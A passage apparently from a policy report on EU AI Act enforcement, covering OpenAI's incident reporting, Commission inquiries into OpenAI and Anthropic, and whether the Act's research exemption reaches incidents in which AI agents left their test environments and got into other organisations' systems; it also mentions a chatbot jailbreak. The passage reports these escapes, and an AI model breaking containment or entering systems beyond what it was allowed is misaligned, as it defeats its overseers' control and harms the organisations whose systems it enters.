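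OpenAI's incident reporting has already raised questions. The company notified the AI Office of the July incident involving Hugging Face, but a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a separate incident involving RubyGems, a software registry. OpenAI said it could not confirm the most serious allegations in that case. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported another incident, involving a German-language website. Euractiv wrote that it had not, while Cornelißen, citing Reuters, wrote that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report.

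*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. It would also be uncertain whether a provider had to report a serious jailbreak if it found no victims.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's best-known inquiries concern AI agents that left their test environments in the summer of 2026 and got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission by 31 July, according to Foo (2026). The AI Office later judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in Constantin (2026). On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

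On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings.

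These incidents were failures of containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. They did not involve the public getting past guardrails to obtain harmful help. Containment often has to work without refusals or filters in a capability evaluation. A company can have excellent misuse guardrails and poor containment, or the reverse. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also lists loss of control and cyber offence as separate risks.

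The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not cover the incidents, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers say this exclusion leaves the Commission without authority over the escapes. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase normally refers to planned trials, so it probably does not cover an accidental escape.

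People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg, however, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This interpretation is easier to defend if a model involved was already on the market, because its provider then had continuing duties under Article 55. For a model not yet released, the Commission would have to explain why a duty to assess risks applied to an activity that the Act excludes. No public decision has resolved this dispute.

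The exemption should matter much less in a case about misuse guardrails. Harbour's chatbot was on the market when the researcher jailbroke it. Article 55 requires providers to document adversarial testing, and Harbour relied on its pre-release tests to justify the release. It could hardly then deny the AI Office the right to examine those tests by arguing that they were exempt research.
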